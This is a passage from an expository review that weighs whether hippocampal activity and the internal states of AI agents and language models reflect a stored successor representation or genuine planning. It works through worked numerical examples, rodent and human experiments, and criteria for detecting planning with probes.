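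In the junction maze, where the rat turns left on four runs out of five, the row for S predicts that the cells for S, J, L and R should fire in the proportions 1, 0.9, 0.648 and 0.162 while the rat is at S. The column for L describes the L cell's firing across the maze. The cell should fire at 65 per cent of its peak rate when the rat is at S, 72 per cent at J, 100 per cent at L, and not at all at R. The population's activity therefore represents places the rat is likely to reach, while each cell's field extends back over the places from which the rat tends to reach the cell's preferred spot.

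### What the hypothesis explains

The backward stretch of place fields is the best-known evidence. If an animal runs along a track in one direction only and γ is 0.9 per step, a cell should fire at 0.9 of its peak one step before its preferred place, at 0.81 two steps before, and not at all once the animal has passed. If the animal instead wanders at random in both directions, the field should be symmetrical and fall to 0.63 of its peak one step away. Carvalho and colleagues cite recordings from 2000 in which rats ran repeatedly along a track in one direction. Place fields in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, became increasingly skewed against the direction of travel.

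Place fields also depend on where the animal can go and what it usually does. They tend to stop at walls and extend along them, as the animal's paths do, and changing the layout of a maze alters nearby fields. When experimenters trained rats to switch between foraging and running directed routes in the same space, place cell firing changed markedly. Carvalho and colleagues call this result only "broadly consistent" with the successor representation (SR). Their caution is fair because a change in behaviour alters the speed and direction of movement as well as the expected future.

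Boundary vector cells could also explain the wall effects. These cells fire when there is a wall at a certain distance and in a certain direction. If they drive place cells, a new wall will change place fields whether or not the hippocampus predicts the future. In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) combined the two ideas by computing successor features of boundary vector cells. Their model gave a good account of what happens when experimenters insert barriers or stretch an enclosure. But its inputs already respond to walls, so its success with barriers doesn't show how much prediction contributes.

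The hypothesis extends to grid cells, which lie in the entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Stachenfeld and colleagues compared these patterns with the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the states that the matrix only scales up or down. Because M is a sum of powers of the transition matrix T, the two have the same eigenvectors, and a pattern that T multiplies by λ is one that M multiplies by

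$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

On a circular track where the animal wanders in both directions, the eigenvectors are waves. With γ at 0.9, M multiplies a constant pattern (λ = 1) by 10, but a pattern that switches sign from one place to the next (λ = −1) by only 0.53. A few slow waves are therefore enough to give a coarse summary of the map. In a two-dimensional arena, the eigenvectors are regular arrays of patches.

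These arrays only partly resemble grid cells, because they are hexagonal only when the arena is. Carvalho and colleagues think this is a minor problem, because realistic constraints, such as non-negative firing rates, make the solutions more hexagonal. They give more weight to distortions. In a trapezoidal enclosure, both real grid cell patterns and the eigenvectors deform, and people in virtual reality misjudge distances in ways that match the deformed eigenvectors.

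### Learning from the order of spikes

The temporal-difference rule of the previous section needs an error signal for every entry of M, and there is no good evidence that the hippocampus computes these signals. Its synapses do follow a simpler rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. The rule captures the order in which cells fire, as a predictive map requires, but only over 20 to 50 milliseconds. A rat takes far longer than that to run from one place field to the next.

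Theta sweeps could close the gap, because they compress a second or more of travel into about a tenth of a second while the cells still fire in the order the rat crosses their fields. In *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 place cells in CA3, the region that feeds CA1, and let the spike-timing rule adjust their connections to 50 cells in CA1. A simulated animal ran one way round a 5-metre loop for half an hour. The learned connections accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in a successor matrix learned by temporal differences. Without the sweeps, they accounted for 63 per cent, lost their forward bias, and took 11.5 minutes instead of 2.5 to reach a moderate match.

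The sweeps mattered less when the animal ran back and forth (88 against 76 per cent), because there was no consistent order to learn. In a two-room arena, the match was 74 per cent after two hours. The fields of the simulated CA1 cells became skewed against the direction of travel, as real ones do. One weakness is that some connections switched between exciting and inhibiting their target, which real synapses do not do.

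In this model, the sweeps only retrace the path the animal is on, and they train the map. Activity that runs ahead of a moving rat may thus help it learn what usually comes next without helping it choose where to go. The researchers who first reported the skew of place fields had already attributed it to a learning rule of this type, so the skew is evidence for plasticity that depends on order. Whether the resulting map can be called an SR depends on how closely the whole pattern of fields follows M.

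### A network that settles on M

Cells in CA3 also excite one another, and a network with such recurrent connections can compute M instead of storing it. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, gave each state its own neuron and set the strength of the connection from one neuron to another equal to the probability of that transition. The network thus stores T. An input φ switches on the neuron for the present state, and on every pass the neurons add up this input and what they receive from one another:

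$$x_{k+1}=\varphi+\gamma\,T^{\top}x_k,\qquad x_0=\varphi$$

Here $x_k$ is the list of activities after *k* passes, and $T^{\top}$ is T with rows and columns exchanged, since activity has to flow from each state to its successors. The factor γ is now the gain of the network, the strength with which neurons respond to one another. With the rat at S in the junction maze, the activities are:

| Pass | S | J | L | R |
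|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.162 |

The activities stop changing after the second pass, when they equal the row of M for S. Each pass adds one term of the series I + γT + γ²T² + …, so the prediction reaches one transition further. In a long one-way corridor, the neuron for a place ten steps ahead receives no input during the first nine passes. On the tenth, its activity rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and stays there.

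The gain sets how far ahead the network predicts. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the same neuron's activity settles at 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, although no connection has changed. An animal with such a network could switch between short and long predictions without further learning, whereas one that stored M in its connections would need a separate matrix for each horizon.

As this network settles, activity spreads from the rat's position to the junction and then into both arms. The network applies a one-step model repeatedly, as a rollout does, but it advances all the branches together, each in proportion to how often the rat takes it. It doesn't use reward or choose a branch, so it isn't searching by the definition used here, even though a recording of its activity would look very much like one from an animal considering its options.

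Fang and colleagues also derived a rule by which the network could learn T. With $J_{ij}$ as the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, it is

$$\Delta J_{ij}=\eta\,x_j(t-1)\Big[x_i(t)-\sum_k J_{ik}\,x_k(t-1)\Big]$$

The bracket is the difference between neuron *i*'s activity now and the activity predicted from its inputs a moment ago. If *i* is more active than predicted, its connections from the recently active neurons grow. All these quantities are available at neuron *i*, which makes the rule more plausible for a brain than one that needs information from elsewhere.

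However, learning became unstable when the gain exceeded 0.6, or 0.8 if the neurons' responses levelled off at high activity. The solution was to keep the gain low during learning and raise it only to retrieve predictions. In one simulation, the network learned at a gain of 0.4 and then computed an accurate SR at 0.9. The simulation does not show whether the hippocampus switches its gain in this way.

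The map an animal learns also depends on the exact form of the learning rule. Experiments suggest that connections within CA3 can grow stronger whenever two cells fire close together, whichever fires first. In *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025) proved that such a rule yields the SR of a different process, whose transitions are the average of the real ones and the same ones run backwards. An animal that always ran clockwise round a loop would acquire the same symmetrical fields as one that wandered both ways, so its CA3 would represent places it had just left as strongly as places it was about to reach. Simulated agents with such a map were better at finding new goals when every move was reversible, but worse when some moves were not.

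### Evidence from people

Researchers can test what people's brains predict by repeatedly showing a sequence and then showing only part of it. Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, showed 35 people four dots in rapid succession, always in the same places and the same order, A-B-C-D. After about 500 repetitions, they sometimes showed only one dot and measured activity in the parts of visual cortex that respond to the places where the other dots would have appeared. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity.

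When B appeared alone, the parts of the primary visual cortex that respond to C and D became more active than the part that responds to A. The difference between later and earlier places was highly reliable across all such trials. The hippocampus has no fine map of the visual field, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier on its activity to recognise the eight possible dot positions. The classifier was right 15 per cent of the time, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, but it also favoured the later places over the earlier ones.

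The direction of the effect is clear, but the evidence that it reflects an SR is weaker. An SR model fitted the visual cortex only modestly better than a model in which dots that occur together reactivate each other (p = 0.028). The fitted discount factor was only 0.14, which gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it 0.02, so the prediction barely extends past one step. A model that linked each dot only to its successor would have predicted almost the same activity. The hippocampus also showed a pattern that faded with distance into both the past and the future of the sequence, which resembles Keck and colleagues' symmetrical map at least as much as a purely forward one.

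*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from single neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw six pictures, each assigned to a point in a hidden triangular network with three outer and three inner points. Only pictures linked in the network could follow each other. The patients did an unrelated task meanwhile, and none reported noticing the network. Many neurons that at first responded to one picture came to respond to the pictures linked to it too, and continued to do so after the order became random again.

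Tacikowski and colleagues then used 546 hippocampal and entorhinal neurons to reconstruct the distances between the six pictures. The result closely resembled the pattern an SR predicts, in which the inner points lie closer together than the number of links between them would suggest, because a random walk returns to them more often. But the sequence could run along every link in both directions, so the pictures likely to come next were also the ones likely to have come just before. The experiment therefore could not separate prediction from memory of the recent past.

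*The Hippocampus Rapidly Integrates Sequence Representations During Novel Multistep Predictions* cites earlier work by its authors on longer sequences, in which the hippocampus represented environments more weakly the further along a learned sequence they were, as discounting would require. The study's main finding, the rapid integration described in its title, fits a stored SR less well, because a stored SR is slow to absorb new transitions and should keep favouring the old sequence.

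### Locked doors

The most direct test of the hypothesis in animals went against it. If place cells encode where the rat can expect to go, closing a route should change their firing even when everything looks the same. Earlier experiments had closed routes with barriers, which also change the shape of the space and the rat's movements. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, avoided this by building a maze of four identical square rooms joined in a ring by swing doors. They could lock each door in one or both directions with small pins at the top, visible to the rat only if it reared up. Otherwise, a locked door looked and felt like an open one until the rat pushed it.

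A bell signalled to the rat which room would contain food next, and the rat then foraged there for at least half a minute. Each recording day had five sessions of about 23 minutes. All four doors were open in the first two sessions and the last. In the third and fourth, either one door was locked both ways or all four opened in one direction only. Across five rats, Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells with the single locked door and 161 with the one-way doors.

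A small calculation shows how large the effect on an SR could be. Suppose a rat moves through a random open door at every step, and γ is 0.9. With all doors open, the SR entry from room A to the adjoining room B is 2.37. If the door between them is locked, the rat has to reach B through the other two rooms, and the entry falls to 1.20. Cells tuned to B should therefore lose about half their activity in A. The effect should be smaller in the real maze, where the rats mostly foraged inside one room, but it should still be visible in fields close to the door.

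The rats quickly learned which doors were locked. Within the first quarter of the first locked session, they were pushing those doors less than the open ones, and they still avoided them in the final session, when the doors were open again. But their place cells did not change to match. Within 25 centimetres of the doors, firing maps from before and after the locking were as similar as maps from two sessions with all doors open. Fields near a locked door did not shrink, move or withdraw from the doorway, and their firing rates did not change. With one door locked, only 13 of the 261 cells changed in a way that could reflect the new layout, and at least as many changed between the first two sessions, when the doors had not changed.

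Duvelle and colleagues also decoded position from place cells, using a decoder like the one described earlier. Maps made with all doors open worked as well for decoding the session with a locked door as for decoding another open session. Most fields did not extend through a doorway even when the rat could pass freely, and fields did not cluster around the doors. In George and colleagues' two-room simulation, by contrast, fields drifted towards the doorway and spread through it.

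Slow learning probably does not explain the mismatch with the SR. The simulated fields of George and colleagues reached three-quarters of their final extent within five minutes, while the rats had about 45 minutes with the locked doors. Duvelle and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the SR may describe place cells well only when behaviour is repetitive enough to amount to a consistent policy. To make the comparison fair, they analysed mainly periods of foraging, when the rats wandered inside one room and seldom used a door. If the cells predict only a second or so ahead, a locked door would make little difference to most of their predictions during those periods. The most relevant sample was also small, with only 56 cells that had fields near a fully locked door.

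These points weaken the result but do not overturn it. The rats knew which doors were locked, but that knowledge did not appear in the firing fields of CA1. It may have been in CA3, in the entorhinal or prefrontal cortex, or in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. It may also have been in patterns that average firing maps do not capture, such as replay, whose paths go around newly placed barriers.

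### A successor code in the subiculum

Five years later, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* that CA1 cells mainly supply the states and that the subiculum computes successor features of them. Many cells in the subiculum fire along walls or in corners. Rodents in an enclosure spend much of their time in corners and run along the walls from one corner to the next, so each corner predicts the others. A map that predicts far enough ahead should therefore link the corners.

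Bennett and colleagues trained successor features on the recorded paths of real animals, using simulated place cells as the features. By the usual criterion, 36 per cent of the model's cells counted as boundary cells, against 41 per cent of cells recorded in the subiculum. In a square enclosure, 5 per cent of the model's cells counted as corner cells, against 7 per cent of real cells and none of the simulated place cells. The researchers then measured how similar activity was between different parts of an enclosure, and compared these similarities in the recordings with those in each model. For the subiculum, the correlation was 0.89 with successor features and 0.79 with the simulated place cells alone. It fell to 0.85 when the successor features were trained on random paths that ignored the walls, so the way the animals moved contributed to the match.

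The SR did not significantly improve on plain place cells for CA1 (0.85 against 0.81). Bennett and colleagues suggest that each region, including CA1, makes predictions from its own inputs. They cite a benchmark study by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which successor features of boundary signals described CA1 better than successor features of place cells did.

The two regions also seemed to differ in how far ahead they predict. At ten steps per second, the best-fitting γ was 0.9 for CA1 cells and 0.995 for cells in the subiculum, which correspond to horizons of about 1 and 20 seconds. A place five seconds ahead thus has a weight of 0.005 in CA1 and 0.78 in the subiculum. If this is right, a goal on the far side of a maze has almost no effect on CA1 fields, and researchers testing the hypothesis have been looking for long-range predictions in the wrong region.

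Some of the evidence for this proposal is weak. Fields near walls in the subiculum skewed against the animal's usual direction of travel (r = −0.22), while those in CA1 did not skew significantly (r = −0.11). But with 147 and 105 cells, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the animals explored simple enclosures, and nobody closed a route. The proposal explains how Duvelle and colleagues could have missed the successor code, but showing that the subiculum contains it would require recordings there in a maze with lockable doors. With a horizon of 20 seconds, the effect of a locked door should be much easier to detect in the subiculum than in CA1.

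Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, present a model with two layers. The first, which they compare to CA3, forms place fields from simulated grid cells and from cells that respond to objects or rewards. The second, which they compare to CA1, turns these place fields into successor features. As in real animals, place fields clustered around objects and rewards, and the clustering around objects already appeared in the first layer. The inputs alone can therefore produce a concentration of fields near a goal, so this concentration is not by itself evidence of prediction.

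The second layer was still useful. Its fields were strongly skewed against the direction of travel, and a simulated animal that used it to learn values found a hidden goal in fewer steps than one that used the first layer. But the model does not explain the locked-door result. Its two-dimensional arena has no walls or doors, and the model places the predictive map in CA1, where Duvelle and colleagues found no effect of the doors.

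The evidence best supports the claim that habitual movement shapes spatial firing, over about a second in CA1 and perhaps much longer in the subiculum. The locked-door results count against the stronger claim that place cells in CA1 store which places can be reached from which others. Supporters can still adjust the brain region, the predictive horizon and the features to fit new results, so the hypothesis is hard to refute until someone fixes all three before an experiment.

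Even a perfect SR in the average firing rates would not explain how Pfeiffer and Foster could decode a path to the home well while the rat sat elsewhere. They built their decoder from average rates. If the cells always fired in the proportions of the row for S when the rat was at S, the decoder would match that pattern to S and give S as the rat's position. It can trace a path to the home well only if the activity departs from its usual pattern for the rat's position, and a stored row does not explain why that would happen.

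## When a predicted future counts as a plan

Even if a stored successor representation (SR) cannot explain the decoded path to the home well, the rat may not be planning. The path could be a single imagined run that the rat never compares with another, or it could be left over from a choice the rat has already made. People call all of these "planning", so it helps to separate them first.

### From expectation to plan

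In the junction maze, where the rat turns left four times out of five, the simplest representation of the future is a stored expectation, which the rat only has to look up. An example is the SR's row for S, which has 0.9 for J, 0.648 for L and 0.162 for R.

In a rollout, the rat instead applies a one-step model repeatedly. Starting from S, the model gives J, and then L or R with the usual probabilities, so one rollout might be S, J, R. Unlike the row, a rollout has a definite order and contains only one arm. Averaging many discounted rollouts reproduces the row. About 800 out of 1,000 end at L, and discounting that fraction by 0.81 gives L's entry, 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648. But a single rollout does not involve a choice, since the rat may imagine going right and then go left.

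In a search, the rat also imagines the alternative. With rewards of 1 at L and 0.5 at R, it compares the run to L, worth 0.81, with the run to R, worth 0.405, and chooses L. This requires different knowledge from forecasting, as *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains for networks that predict the outcomes of actions. A forecast only has to match the future that occurs, but a planner has to know how the outcomes of several candidate actions compare, and most of those outcomes never happen.

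For example, suppose the left arm is worth 0.52 and the right arm 0.50. A model that estimates 0.82 and 0.70 has large errors but still ranks the better arm first. With estimates of 0.50 and 0.51, the errors are tiny, but the model ranks the worse arm first. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* measures this kind of failure by repeatedly restoring a simulator to the same state, running a different sequence of actions each time, and comparing the outcome of the model's top-ranked sequence with the best outcome available.

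A plan is a represented future course of action that a system has selected for its predicted consequences and that guides its behavior. It can outlast the search that produced it. Suppose L is empty, and the rat compares the arms at S, chooses R, and keeps "turn right" in memory as it runs. A brain recording at J will show a representation of the right arm but not the left. The left arm's absence is not evidence against planning, because the rat has already finished its search. A rat with a plan can also be inflexible. If the experimenter moves the food while the rat is running to J, and the rat does not search again, it will go to the wrong arm.

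If R remains the better arm for months, the rat may come to turn right simply because it is at J. This habit came from planning, but the rat no longer needs to represent R in order to turn. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between background planning, in which a model of the world helps an agent to evaluate its policy, and decision-time planning, in which the model is an active part of the policy.

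Background planning can also improve a stored expectation. Russek and colleagues describe an agent, SR-Dyna, that replays remembered steps between decisions. With each replayed step, it updates its expected visits, assuming it will take the best next action under the current rewards. When it has to decide, it only looks up the result. A probe might decode an excellent route from such an agent, and the route would be excellent because of many comparisons. But it would be more like a habit than a plan, because the agent made those comparisons earlier, one step at a time, and never chose the route as a whole.

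### Two published criteria

Bush and colleagues define plans as sequences of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. The agent does not need an explicit world model to make these predictions. The definition excludes background planning. Bush and colleagues compare it with the classical AI view of planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and with a neuroscience definition of planning as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

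Evaluation is the most important of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, because a predictor can come close to meeting the first. Their probes decoded whether the Sokoban player would enter a square again, and from which side. These facts depend on the network's own future behaviour, and they argue that a planner would naturally represent such facts. But an SR also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the player's policy is fixed and deterministic, the SR has positive entries for exactly the squares that the player will enter.

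Hanna and Ameisen study language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They define a model as planning if its representation of a future word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. For example, a model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an" instead of "a", and then to write "accountant".

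Hanna and Ameisen do not count "The capital of Texas is Austin" as evidence of planning. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it can predict the word "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation has not shaped the word in between. For the same reason, they doubt that models plan the animals in their story experiment. One model wrote of a "small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious, so it could have chosen those adjectives without planning for a fox.

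This criterion does not require evaluation. The model may retrieve "accountant" from memory without evaluating any other word or what would follow from it. The criterion can also exclude a real plan. A rat at S may have searched and chosen R, but it must run to J whichever arm it chooses, so its plan affects no action before the turn. The table applies both definitions to the five cases and extends Hanna and Ameisen's definition from words to actions.

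| Case | Bush and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Stored expectation | No, because the agent forms no sequence of actions to evaluate | Yes, if it affects both an earlier step and the outcome |
| Single rollout | No, unless the agent evaluates it and acts on the result | Only if it steers the agent towards its own endpoint |
| Search | Yes, if the result influences action | Only if the chosen future then shapes the steps before it |
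| Plan kept after search | Yes | Yes, if an earlier step depends on it |
| Habit that came from planning | No | No, if the agent no longer represents the outcome |

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) offer a third criterion, designed for partly automated testing, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) that promotes a future word, then suppress it at an earlier point in the text. They say the model was planning if this changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the future word from the text. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, they call the process improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the future word was already in the prompt or if the suppression produces nonsense.

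The weakness of this test is that any disturbance early in a sequence can change what comes later. If an experimenter diverted the rat through a side door, its next step would change and it would never reach L, whether or not L had been its goal. Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the context suit the word is stricter in this respect.

### The deflationary argument

The case against reading plans into decoded futures has two premises and a conclusion:

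1. Learning to predict is enough to make future states decodable.
2. Planning would make the same states decodable.
3. Therefore, decodability alone does not favour planning.

The always-left rat shows that the first premise can be true, but it is not true of every future. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from the activity of three language models as they continued ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did about as well as a guess based on word frequencies, even though the models had been trained extensively on prediction. In rhyming couplets, where the first line restricts the last word of the second, probes did much better at a similar distance.

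So the first premise holds only where the present narrows down the future and the system has learned how. A sceptic has to show this separately for each decoded future. That is easy for a rat that always turns left, but harder when a decoder can identify in advance the runs on which the rat turns right, because a fixed row for S cannot distinguish those runs from the others.

The sceptic could also argue that the probe did the planning. A decoder that produces a route one move at a time and sees its earlier answers could work out the remaining moves itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this in a study of an agent that navigates grids. The decoder has to produce the whole plan at once from a fixed set of activations, so success is better evidence of what the agent represents.

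The second premise is correct about the destination. A rat that has chosen L by searching represents L, as does a rat that merely expects to go there. But search should make other things decodable too, such as the order of the steps and, for a while, the option the rat rejected. Planning also doesn't make every description of the future decodable. Bush and colleagues tried to decode which action the Sokoban player would take a given number of steps ahead, up to ten. Those probes were only slightly better than probes of the raw board, although the probes for individual squares worked well.

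The conclusion can be stated in terms of probabilities. If D is the finding, then

$$\frac{P(\text{planning}\mid D)}{P(\text{prediction}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{prediction})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{planning})}{P(D\mid\text{prediction})}$$

Suppose D is only that L is decodable while the rat is at S. If D has probability 0.95 under planning and 0.9 under prediction, it raises the odds of planning by a factor of just 1.06. Now suppose D is that the decoder identifies the unusual runs to the right in advance. If the probabilities are 0.5 under planning and 0.05 under prediction, the odds of planning rise tenfold. The argument is therefore sound when researchers know only that a future state is decodable. It does not apply to findings about which future state is decodable, in what order and when. It also does not favour prediction, since a finding that both accounts explain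 equally well leaves the odds unchanged.

A sceptic could favour prediction because it is simpler. An SR needs no search, and an agent can learn it with the same rule it uses for values. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a network to learn, so language models may acquire it only after simpler ways to improve run out. They add that ordinary training on text may weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" anyway and can continue from there. Models that must continue from their own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, may be under more pressure. The starting odds of planning over prediction should therefore depend on how a system learned.

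They should also depend on its environment. A Sokoban board of 64 squares with no walls allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, so a complete SR table for it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Each new wall layout would need another table. The rules of the game fit in a few sentences. A network could compress the table, but to forecast correctly on unfamiliar boards, it would still have to work out which moves are possible. Simplicity thus favours stored prediction for a rat on a familiar track more than for a network that solves new puzzles. And if an animal's behaviour on detours already shows that it has a one-step model, assuming it also uses the model for rollouts adds little complexity.

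### Why causal use does not settle the matter

Researchers often respond to doubts about a probe by changing the activity it reads. Ma and Rui distinguish "planning-compatible representations", from which a probe can read a future rhyme, from "causally active planning sites", where substituting activity from another couplet changes the rhyme. In most of the models they tested, this substitution had little or no effect at the line break, even where probes worked well. The substitution test helps rule out information that a model does not use, but a successor representation (SR) would pass it.

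Suppose the only reward in the maze is at L, worth 1, and the side door leads in one step to a bowl worth 0.5. The rat values the maze at 0.648 and the door at 0.45, so it enters the maze. If an experimenter could lower the entry for L from 0.648 to 0.4, the rat would take the door. The rat's representation of reaching L would therefore have caused both its first step and its arrival at L. This would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, if we applied them to a maze, even though the rat has only multiplied stored numbers by rewards.

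In any agent that computes value as *V* = *Mr*, changing an entry of *M* also changes the value, by the size of the change times the reward, and a large enough change will alter the choice. This is an inference from the formula, and neither Hanna and Ameisen nor Bush and colleagues make it. A successful intervention therefore shows that the system uses the representation, but not whether it searched.

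The effect on the rest of the represented future is more informative. Suppose the experimenter removes J from what the rat represents at S. In a stored row, the entry for L remains 0.648, although the rat can't reach L without passing through J. In the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues, silencing the neuron for J would also silence those for L and R, which receive their activity from it. Neither system would search for another route. Now suppose the rat also knows a longer passage from S to L that it never takes. If the rat searches, it should find this passage, which should then appear in its neural activity.

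### Hard cases

An SR computed afresh looks much more like thinking than a stored one does. Because Fang and colleagues' network looks one transition further ahead with each pass, extra time can improve an agent's choices. The difference from search is easiest to see in the values. Recomputing the SR and multiplying it by the rewards gives the same result as repeating

$$V_{k+1}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,s')\,V_k(s')$$

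where T describes what the agent usually does. A full search for the best behaviour can instead use value iteration,

$$V_{k+1}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$$

where *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to *s′*. The maximum compares the available actions at every state. If the only reward is now at R, worth 1, both calculations need the same number of passes to reach a final value for S. The SR gives 0.162, because the rat usually turns left, and value iteration gives 0.81. Improvement with time is therefore not enough to show search. It matters what the calculation is improving towards.

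Russek and colleagues explain why an SR cannot easily include the maximum. Picking the best action at each future state requires using rewards during the prediction, whereas an SR predicts states first and applies rewards afterwards. An agent could, however, run the recurrent network once for each action available now and compare the results. By the definition used here, that is a search, but only one choice deep, because everything after the next action still follows habit.

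Generalised policy improvement also compares consequences at decision time, but it uses the futures of stored policies rather than generating new ones. Barreto and colleagues note that the maximum it takes over these policies' values is generally not the value of any single policy. The agent may therefore act in ways that none of its stored futures describes.

*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) describes a method between simple improvement of one policy and full planning. The agent learns a model of where each policy leads over a short horizon. The method moves closer to planning by also evaluating combined policies, which follow several of these policies in sequence and switch to the next with probability α after each step. To evaluate a combination, the agent draws a future state from one policy's model and continues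 from there with another's, so it never has to try the combination in the world.

In the earlier salt example, the route to the salt turns right and then left, so neither stored policy reaches it. Suppose the rat instead evaluates "go right, then go left" with α at 0.5. It reaches the salt only if it stays with "go right" after entering the maze and switches after the next step, which happens with probability 0.25. This raises the maze's value from 0 to 0.25 × 0.729, or about 0.18, but the rat still takes the side door, which is worth 0.45.

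If α is 1, the policy changes after every step. The sequence "right, right, left" then always leads to the salt, and the maze has its full value of 0.729. But the agent is using a one-step model to compare sequences of single moves, which is ordinary search. Choosing from stored policies and searching therefore differ in degree, depending on how many future choices the agent leaves open when it makes the comparison.

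A network that has learned to imitate a planner raises another difficulty. Suppose it trains on a million puzzle positions, each with the move that a search program chose. It may learn to recognise positions and recall moves, or it may learn to search. Either method would produce the same moves on those million positions, so telling them apart would require testing the network on new positions or examining its inner workings. If it merely recalls moves, a probe may still decode good futures from it, because the program chose moves that led to them. In that case, the network reproduces the results of the program's comparisons without making any itself.

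Real systems can combine a trained policy with search. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes agents that train a policy on the results of a computationally intensive tree search and then use that policy to narrow later searches. In such an agent, a decoded future might be a suggestion from the policy that the search has not yet checked. It would become a plan only once the agent had compared it with an alternative and kept it.

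The extreme case is Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses one model to predict the world and another to predict its own future behaviour, estimates the value of each action available now, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between the two models. The paper adds that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

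Such an agent can get stuck because of what it believes about its own future actions. A rat that is certain it will turn right at the second fork expects to find water there, not salt. When it needs salt, it takes the side door, so it never corrects its belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, however many steps the agent looks ahead, there is an environment in which a pessimistic belief of this kind keeps it from the best behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes occasional random actions as a remedy and proves that, under its assumptions, the agent then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

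An agent that compares only its next actions may still behave in ways that are hard to distinguish from a planner's, and a probe might decode a good route many steps ahead. The rest of the route is a forecast of what the agent will do, and the forecast is good because the agent has made many such comparisons in the past. By the definition used here, this is a shallow search followed by a prediction, and the later part of the route is not a plan.

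### What each account predicts

These cases suggest looking for several signs together. One of the most useful is whether the predicted future changes at the same time as the agent's choice. When food moves from L to R, an agent with an SR may change its choice at once, but because M contains no rewards, the visits it predicts stay the same until the agent's behaviour has changed and M has been updated. If the agent searches, the future it represents should change along with its choice. Researchers need to decode M or the plan itself to see this difference, because a probe for the next action could detect the new choice in either kind of agent.

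The table assumes that the agent has learned of any change before it chooses. The search column also assumes that the agent searches again instead of following an old plan.

| What researchers examine | If the system predicts with an SR | If the system searches and forms a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Order of states | A mixture of likely states, weighted by probability and delay; recomputing the SR can add a gradual spread outwards | A particular route, with each step possible from the one before |
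| Rejected alternatives | Other options appear in proportion to how often the agent takes them | Options appear during the choice, even ones the agent rarely takes, and their consequences determine which one remains |
| Change of reward | Choices often adapt at once, but can be wrong if the old policy seldom reaches the new reward; predicted visits stay the same at first | The choice and the represented route change together |
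| Change of transitions | A stored SR stays wrong until the agent relearns it from experience or replay; a recomputed SR adapts but still assumes the old policy | The agent finds a new route at once, including one it has never taken |
| More computing time | No benefit for a stored SR; a recomputed SR reaches further ahead, then settles on what the old policy would bring | Better choices on problems that need a deeper search, until the search is complete |
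| Intervention on the decoded content | Values and choices change; a stored SR keeps its other entries, and a recomputed SR changes only what follows from the edited state | The agent follows the new content as a route, or searches again and changes the other steps to fit |

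## Tests that change rewards, routes or options

In a revaluation test, an animal, a person or a program first learns a task. The experimenter then changes one part of it and observes the learner's next choice. The learner encounters the change only where it occurs, because repeating the whole route would let even stored values adapt.

### The standard design in numbers

Suppose a person learns two sequences of pictures, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. Picture 5 brings a reward of 10 and picture 6 a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, starting at picture 1 has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and starting at picture 2 has a value of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the person should prefer to start at picture 1.

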